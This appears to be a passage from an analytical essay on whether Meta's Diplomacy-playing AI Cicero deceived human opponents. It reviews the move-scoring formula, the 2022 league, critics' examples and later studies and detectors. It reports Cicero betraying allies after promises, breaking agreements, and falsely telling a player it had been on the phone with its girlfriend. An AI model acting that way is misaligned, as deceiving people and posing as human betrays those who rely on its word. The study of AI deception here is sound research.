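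The reasons Cicero gave for its moves are an especially weak point. The language model received the planner's moves but not the calculations behind them, so any reason it gave was a guess at what a person would say. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a game in which Cicero, as Turkey, said it would move a fleet into the Black Sea to support a human player's attack on Romania, but another Turkish unit was already providing that support. According to the post, the real purpose was probably to threaten the human player, though Cicero may just have been confused.

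### What a promise was worth

Cicero's final choice of move did give some weight to what it had said. It picked the move a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

where u(a) is Cicero's expected final score and τ(a) is the probability that a person would make the move, given the board and the conversation. Suppose Cicero has promised to support an ally. The imitation model gives the promised move a probability of 0.5 and a betrayal 0.01. The second term is then about −0.002 for keeping the promise and −0.014 for breaking it. The difference, 0.003 × ln 50, is about 0.012, so Cicero betrays its ally only if that raises its expected score by more than 0.012.

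On this scale the maximum score for a game is 1 and the average is 1/7, or about 0.143, so a promise is worth only 1.2 percentage points of the final score. In the league, a player's score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held at the end. If six players held five centres each and the seventh held four, a player with five would score 15.1%. Taking one centre from another player with five would raise that to 21.4%. A betrayal that increased the chance of finishing with that extra centre by about 20 percentage points would therefore outweigh the promise.

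The term also measures what people tend to do, and only indirectly whether Cicero is keeping its word. In a position where human players often betray their allies, the imitation model might give betrayal a probability of 0.1, and keeping the promise would then be worth only about 0.005. Brown and colleagues say the term made Cicero prefer consistency with its dialogue when "multiple actions had similar predicted values", so it worked roughly as a tie-breaker.

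Even so, Cicero normally didn't plan to break a promise about the current turn when it made it, because the promised move had already won under this rule. A betrayal then required the calculation to change, perhaps because of a third player's message or the ally's own reply. If that reply revealed that the ally trusted the promise and had left a province undefended, betrayal could become more attractive. In a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, the writer Gwern argues that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". That seems right, because each of Cicero's messages could match its plan while the system as a whole still exploited people who believed them.

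### The 2022 league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August 19 and October 13, 2022, against 82 different people. Its mean score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The website had a general notice about AI research, but the team did not tell players which games included Cicero until the study was over. They feared that people would treat a known bot differently, as some players had tried to do in an earlier experiment. As in 2017, the researchers were the first source of the false belief that everyone in the game was human.

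Conversation seems to have helped Cicero coordinate. The researchers compared its final orders with those it would have given before anyone spoke. The comparison showed a rise from 2.1 to 2.6 per game in supports between Cicero and another player that matched an actual move. The figure for human players was 3.5, so Cicero's advantage probably came more from planning than from unusually good cooperation.

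The result shows that an agent can beat most human players without a component for inventing lies. It is much weaker evidence that Cicero was honest, because the league measured scores, not how often players kept their word. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study with human players, makes a similar point about the original evaluation.

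## The case that Cicero deceived its opponents, and the evidence

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) make the best-known criticism of Cicero in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people, published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. They quote Lewis's statement that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" and answer that "this is not true".

"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" defines deception by behaviour, so it has to show that Cicero regularly misled other players in order to win, but not that Cicero intended to. It argues that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then kept, and that Cicero failed on both counts.

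### The critics' examples

In one league game Cicero played France, and people played Germany and England. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if any power moved into the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin and that England thought France was supporting him. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero allied with England only after it had planned the betrayal with Germany.

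In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both players promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another case, Cicero was playing Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia. When the player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. That may have been the reason, or the language model may only have produced what a person would write, since it never received the planner's calculations.

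In the last example, Cicero's infrastructure went down for ten minutes during a game. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its makers, made the exchange public in 2022. The answer was false regardless of which moves Cicero planned, so a later change of plan can't excuse it.

Park and colleagues suggest that this answer may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a human. They have no evidence that it did, and a simpler explanation is that people who go quiet in an online game often give this kind of excuse. But the message is worse than an ordinary invention because Meta's researchers hadn't told the players which games included an AI. Nobody at the table had agreed to play against one, and the mention of a girlfriend supported a false belief that the researchers had already created.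 The message is a good argument for the "bot-or-not" laws that Park and colleagues want, which would require companies to distinguish AI systems clearly from people.

The critics' case is strongest when it doesn't depend on any single message being a lie. Gwern argues that honesty is a property of the whole system, which fits the demilitarized zone well, because England could lose territory by believing a truce that Cicero had sincerely offered. If the system chose among honest messages by favouring those that led to the best results for Cicero, it could also favour ones that left a partner open to attack, even though nobody had designed it to do that.

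### Can a change of mind explain the North Sea messages?

Because Cicero recomputed its plan with every message, it could technically have planned to attack England while talking to Germany, planned to support England while talking to England, and then gone back to the attack. Every message would then have been true when Cicero sent it. The order of the messages can't rule this out, because an agreement in a chat with Germany didn't bind the planner. Park and colleagues are too quick to infer deception from that order.

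But this reading is an unconvincing defence of Cicero's honesty. It requires Cicero to have changed its plans twice within a few messages, each time in a way that suited the player it was addressing. By the last message, Cicero was describing England's mistaken belief to the player who would profit from it. If a plan only has to last as long as it takes to write a sentence, hardly any promise can count as a lie. A partner could then learn almost nothing about what Cicero was going to do from Lewis's assurance that its messages match its current plans.

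A third possibility, which neither side discusses, is that Cicero's promise did not reflect any plan. Cicero promised to help only if someone invaded. The design tied messages to planned moves, but a conditional promise doesn't correspond neatly to any one move. The language model may just have produced what people usually write to a nervous neighbour, with no corresponding plan from the planner. That would be neither a lie about a plan nor a change of plan, though England would have been no better off.

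Cicero therefore probably deceived England in the behavioural sense, at least in this game. The transcript doesn't establish the stronger claim that the deception was premeditated.

The demilitarized zone case is easier to explain as a change of mind, since Cicero made the agreement before it planned to attack. Park and colleagues count it as deception because they require a speaker to keep a commitment as well as mean it. That standard is too strict, because a player who openly calls off a truce after seeing the other side mass its fleets has broken a commitment without deceiving anyone. Cicero's behaviour looks deceptive because it took the new plan to Germany and apparently said nothing to England.

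The critics' evidence is weaker on how often Cicero deceived its opponents. Their definition of deception requires a regular pattern, and they write that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies". But they describe only a few cases from 40 games, at least two of them from the same game, and give no rate. The 2017 paper also reported "numerous cases" of feigned interest without giving a rate.

### The replies to the critics

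Meta hasn't defended Lewis's statement. When the *Patterns* version came out, Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions, according to an AFP report published by Inquirer, *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*. Meta said that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that its researchers had built the models solely to play Diplomacy. Lewis seems to have made no public reply.

Meta's answer points towards a common defence, that Diplomacy players expect to be lied to. This is a good argument that Cicero did little wrong by misleading England about a fleet, but it doesn't show that Cicero was honest, which is what its makers claimed. The defence also covers only the lies that players expect. Diplomacy players accept that an ally may attack them, but they haven't accepted that the ally may be a machine that falsely claims to have a girlfriend.

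Another reply is that Meta published the transcripts in which the critics found their examples. This counts in the team's favour, because a company trying to hide Cicero's behaviour is unlikely to have released the evidence. But as Park and colleagues point out, the *Science* paper didn't report these cases, and releasing the transcripts afterwards didn't help the people who had played.

### What a study with human players found

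Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception". The best test of that claim is *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, for which an independent group ran 24 new games. The researchers thank Lewis for "valuable insights into Cicero's communication", the closest thing on record to a contribution from him after 2022.

Each game had two to four human players, whom the researchers recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 for about three hours. Copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. The players knew they would face a computer and had to guess which of the others were Cicero. They entered their planned moves before any talking began. They also labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or a lie. In all, the players and Cicero exchanged 27,665 messages.

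Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. It also finished with more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers, averaging 7.9 as Austria against their 1.0.

People took 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. This gap is weak evidence that Cicero lied more, because the players were poor judges of lies. Experts reviewed 1,868 of the messages that players had received and found 12 lies. The players had suspected five of those, along with 284 messages that the experts considered honest. Players were probably more suspicious of Cicero partly because it seemed to be a machine. By the end of a game they could usually identify it, with an average F-score of 0.81 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect).

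The researchers' other measure uses software to extract the moves that a message commits the sender to. If any of those moves is missing from the sender's final orders, the message counts as a broken commitment. The Cicero team had tested only whether messages matched Cicero's plan at the time, so the new measure also catches promises that Cicero may have meant and later dropped. The researchers call these broken promises deception even without deceptive intent, because the other player acts on a false belief.

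| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, which counts broken commitments as a share of all messages rather than of promises, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. But Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat, against 107 for a person, so the totals per player per game were nearly the same, at about 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for a human. The figures suggest that Cicero was about as reliable as the people it played. They don't show that it was more honest, and they certainly don't support calling it a master of deception.

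The measure is also rough. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, they found that only 20 of the 39 the software had flagged were real broken commitments (a precision of 0.51), and that it had missed another eight (a recall of 0.71). One false alarm was a conditional promise that the software classified as a plain commitment to move. Because about half the flags were wrong, the gap between Cicero and people could partly reflect differences in how well the software handles their writing styles.

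More seriously for this dispute, the software can't detect a false promise of alliance. It missed a human playing Italy who accepted Cicero's offer of an alliance with "Of course!" and then deceived it, and a human playing Germany who agreed to a demilitarized zone and then moved into it. These are the kinds of promise that matter most to Park and colleagues, so a low rate of broken commitments can't refute their examples.

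One detail in the study supports Lewis, because it suggests that people in this game also make promises in good faith and break them minutes later. In a sample of messages sent by people, the experts judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. In some of the other 13, the sender may have been covering up or careless. Others look like real changes of mind, such as when a French player agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message true and then moved there.

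### How much talking helped

If Cicero was a skilled manipulator, it should have been good at getting people to change their moves. The study counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that they had not originally planned. The detection software was better at this task, with a precision of 0.81. Cicero and people both made such suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but people's suggestions to other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. The result may understate how persuasive Cicero was in 2022, because these players knew that a machine was playing and many had worked out which player it was.

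The researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. The three wrote normal English in a third of the games, sent only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. They did best with messages about moves, but gained just 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

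So Cicero's strength lay mainly in its moves. This casts doubt on the claim by Park and colleagues that repeated deception helped it to "an overwhelming first-place victory" in the North Sea game. It might well have won that game anyway. Still, games among copies of Cicero are poor evidence about people, who were somewhat easier to persuade. A lie can also cause a player to lose a fleet without changing who wins the game.

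### Detecting deceptive proposals

The same group went on to build a detector for deceptive offers. *Should I Trust You?* uses Cicero's own value function, its estimate of how well a player will do after a given set of moves. Suppose player j asks player i to make the move â_i and promises to make â_j in return. Player i had been planning a_i, and j's alternative is to betray i with a_j. The detector calculates three quantities:

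- Bait: u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j), which is what i gains by accepting if j keeps the promise.
- Switch: u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j), which is what i loses if j breaks it.
- Edge: u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j), which is what j gains from i's acceptance when j is going to betray i.

In the paper's example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia while Austria could attack Italy's position at Trieste. Three values, all positive, describe the offer. The bait (about 0.054) means it is attractive to Italy, the switch (about 0.102) that it is dangerous to accept, and the edge (about 0.011) that it is profitable for a dishonest Austria. A classifier combines these values with the wording of the message.

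The detector was tested on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, which gives a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.238. Human players had a precision of about 0.25 and a recall of 0.20. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters caught more than half of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. Of the 61 lies that the detector missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal about moves.

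The researchers also ran the method on a large collection of games that included Cicero's. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of the flags they checked. The researchers don't give a separate rate for Cicero, so the results don't show how often Cicero deceived people. But the method offers a way to find promises that a player would gain by breaking, which earlier counts of broken promises could not do.

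### General language models at Diplomacy

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and millions of human messages, but by 2025 general language models could play full games of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compared the models' promises with their later moves and found that they broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often, perhaps because those are easier to keep. They were also more likely to betray their immediate neighbours, who are a player's natural first allies and later its rivals.

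These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, because they are shares of promises, while Cicero's figure is a share of all messages. A model may also break a promise because it planned poorly, but one that breaks most of its promises of support is an unreliable ally whatever the reason. The result makes Cicero's honesty measures look more worthwhile, since a capable model without them doesn't seem to keep its promises by default.

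### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is over the definition of deception. Lewis's statement was about intention, and Park and colleagues answered it with a definition that leaves intention out. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also uses a functional definition, based on research into how animals mislead each other. A functional definition is better for judging risk, because the harm to England is the same whether or not Cicero intended to deceive. Lewis's narrower claim should still be tested separately. Meta released Cicero's code, so researchers could rebuild the North Sea position, run the conversation many times and record the plan behind each promise to England. If the plan was usually to help the attack, Cicero lied in the intentional sense. To test for deception in the functional sense, they could ask human players what they believe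 after each message, then check whether their mistaken beliefs raise Cicero's score.

The sides also differ on whether Cicero deceived a partner by staying silent after its plan changed. Lewis's account treats the change as innocent, while the 2024 study counts the broken promise as deception. Silence seems misleading when Cicero knows, or has just written to someone else, that the partner is relying on the old plan. An experiment could test how much this silence helped Cicero by comparing the original with a version that had to immediately tell every player it had made a promise to when its plan changed. If that version scored much worse against people, then the original owed part of its success to beliefs it had created and left uncorrected.

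The hardest disagreement is over whether to judge each message or the whole game. Cicero's designers checked messages one at a time, and Gwern objects that exploitation can arise between them. The two views predict different patterns of broken promises. If Cicero changed its mind innocently, it should have broken promises about as often when a partner had relied on them as in similar positions where the partner had not. If it exploited trust, it should have broken them more often when the promise itself had led the partner to leave something undefended. The switch and edge values from the 2025 detector could be used to find those positions in the published transcripts, but someone would first have to label the promises of alliance by hand.
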